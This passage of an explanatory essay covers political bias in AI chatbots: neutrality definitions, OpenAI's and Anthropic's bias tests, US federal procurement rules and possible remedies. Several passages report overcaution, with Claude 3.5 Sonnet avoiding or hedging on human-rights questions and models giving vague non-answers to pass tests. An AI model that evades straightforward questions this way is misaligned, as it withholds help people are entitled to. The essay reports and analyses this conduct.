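where M is the model's answer to question x, and K and L are any two sets of information about the user. Under this rule, a Democrat in Michigan and a Republican in Ohio should get almost the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires different ones. When ChatGPT's memory moved its election answers slightly towards each user's side, it became less neutral by one definition and more neutral by the other.

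Presenting several views can also distort the facts by making a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their experiment may contain an example. They turned the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought a chatbot should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly, although it presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of ordinary political questions.

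Whether Claude's caution was a fault depends on the right in question. Presenting two sides on freedom from torture would be absurd, but people can reasonably dispute the right to paid holidays, which the Declaration also includes. The percentages are also rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and agreement in a small human check was only 75%.

### Who could be harmed

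Voters are the most obvious people a lean could treat unfairly. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier study that Jillian Fisher also worked on, Democrats and Republicans discussed American political topics with a chatbot and then made decisions about them. The researchers gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version without telling them which. In one of the two experiments, people had to take a side on unfamiliar topics. In later work, Fisher and colleagues cite the study as evidence that slanted chatbots can change political opinions and decisions, even when users know about the slant.

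People are probably easiest to sway on subjects they know little about. The researchers had also slanted these chatbots deliberately, so a default assistant that usually mentions both sides would presumably have a weaker effect in any one conversation. But a small effect in the same direction could still matter if it reached millions of people.

A lean can also harm people whose views the chatbot leaves out or caricatures, and not only conservatives. In tests by Santurkar and colleagues, Americans aged 65 and over were among the groups whose views the models matched worst. The experiments with writing requests also suggested that someone who argues against a model's default position may get a weaker draft than someone who argues for it.

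Other people depend on a chatbot's judgement without having chosen to use one. American federal agencies already use language models to deliver benefits and services (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). A reader can argue with a slanted essay, but someone whose application or post a model has marked down may never see the reasoning, and has little chance of being heard if everyone believes the system is neutral. The measured effects of this kind are small so far, as with the hate-speech detectors that Feng and colleagues trained on partisan text.

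### OpenAI's test

Two large developers have published their own tests of political bias, each based on a different standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version opens with the claim that the country is being invaded.

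GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's own model, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- declining to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero, so a score of 0.1 may be closer to the ideal than it looks.

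Charged liberal questions drew the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This fits the earlier finding that models adopt the positions of left-leaning users more readily. But some of the difference could come from OpenAI's questions, which differ in more than political slant. On the border, the charged liberal question condemns existing spending as racist, while the conservative one asks why the government doesn't send the military.

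OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

The score can't show whether a model leans left or right. The test also leaves out web search, which strongly influenced Grok's voting recommendations. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the test measures something other than the objectivity OpenAI talks about. He has a point, since two of the five faults concern how the chatbot treats the user's views, and a model could avoid both and still favour one party's policies.

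A deeper problem is that OpenAI wrote the standard, supplied the grader (GPT-5) and intends to use the test in training. A model trained to meet the standard of objectivity that GPT-5 applies should score well, whether or not voters would agree with the score.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political sides. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The model does well if its two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported, and badly if one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets bullet points.

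| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its standing instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude didn't come first in its own developer's test, which is mildly reassuring about the test's fairness. But Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5 might have done better with the one it has in ChatGPT.

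A model can pass a test of even-handedness without balancing each answer, by writing two equally one-sided essays for opposing sides. This is reasonable when both users asked for persuasion. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers in the main test, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed only 85% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would still agree on

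0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

or 82% of them. So 92% is well above chance, but it leaves room for a good deal of disagreement about the pairs that matter, the doubtful ones.

The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and opinions differed. Claude failed such pairs for not engaging with the request. Claude's stricter reading seems right to me because such an answer isn't very useful, but Llama's low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

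Later Claude models have scored much the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader review under way with three outside organisations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a score within about a point of those for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and a refusal rate of 4.7%. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, but the main score hardly reflects this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still includes the test, but scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish one Claude model from the next.

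A model with a high score can still lean by other standards. Claude models leaned left on Pew's survey questions and in the Washington Post's test. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a model can help both sides equally well when they ask and still favour one side when a question leaves the choice to the model.

### The US government's rules

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". By then, the federal government required the language models it bought to be neutral.

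*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order issued that July, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

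The order supports these rules with three incidents rather than test scores. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which clearly fails to treat mirrored requests equally. A third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

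Because that part of the rule uses the word "intentionally", a lean that a model picked up from its training text may not break it. Vendors can also comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations, so the order is closer to a requirement for transparency about the system than to a demand for neutral answers.

The two principles can also conflict. The order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarised research on discrimination could satisfy the first principle and be accused of violating the second. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

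Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, followed with guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles but left out the reference to DEI. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo sets no score that a model has to reach, exempts national security systems, and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

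Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter safeguards, supports the goal of unbiased government AI but thinks the memo can't achieve it. Vendors evaluate themselves, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. She points to Grok, which xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply to the government for 18 months. A coalition that included her organisation warned that Grok violated the order, citing the chatbot's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, yet the government kept expanding its use. If agencies enforce neutrality against some companies' slants but ignore others, the rule will itself be partisan.

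Industry had different complaints. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause on AI. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and that the disputed points included the "unbiased AI principles".

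The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to produce an accurate and objective model. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The government's right to test partly answers Hickok's objection to self-evaluation. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the wording could still change because a formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

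The Pentagon has kept the original language. Its guidance of 20 October 2026 makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates that each branch can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company could therefore sell the same model to two parts of the government under contracts with differently worded duties.

### What reduces a lean

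Telling a model to be neutral is the easiest remedy. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did this, readers saw less slant and trusted the answers more. Anthropic says its standing instructions make a "substantial difference", but gives no figure.

Instructions may change the tone more than the substance. Asking Gemma 3 27B to play a centrist made its answers much milder, but most still leaned the same way. A model can also follow instructions by giving vague answers, and an automated test may reward this, as GPT-5's lenient grading of Llama 4 shows. The instructions are also separate from the model, so a business that builds its own product on Claude can leave them out. Anthropic therefore encourages developers to copy its wording.

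Retraining a model changes its default answers for every user. OpenAI's reported 30% improvement is the clearest figure, but it compares generations of models that differ in much more than their political training. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for traits such as answering in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. Anthropic doesn't compare the same model with and without this training, so the effect is unknown.

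Retraining a model has less predictable side effects than giving it an instruction. Training GPT-4.1 on supposedly balanced economics answers also shifted its answers on other subjects slightly to the right, and the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truth mostly leaned left. A company that retrains a model to fix one political complaint would have to retest it on everything else.

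User choice has the largest measured effect, since every model shifted a long way when Bućan and colleagues assigned it political roles. Companies offer ordinary users milder settings. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and style that "don't change the facts". They may also leave unchanged which facts the chatbot emphasises, and that emphasis can account for much of a lean.

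Stronger personalisation would let people change a default lean they dislike, but they might then hear only what they already believe. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. Switching to another company's chatbot offers only limited help while most chatbots lean the same way.

Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings by type of issue, with separate labels for different countries and languages. The label would help a school or newspaper choose a model. It would protect individual readers less if a slanted chatbot can influence people who know about the slant.
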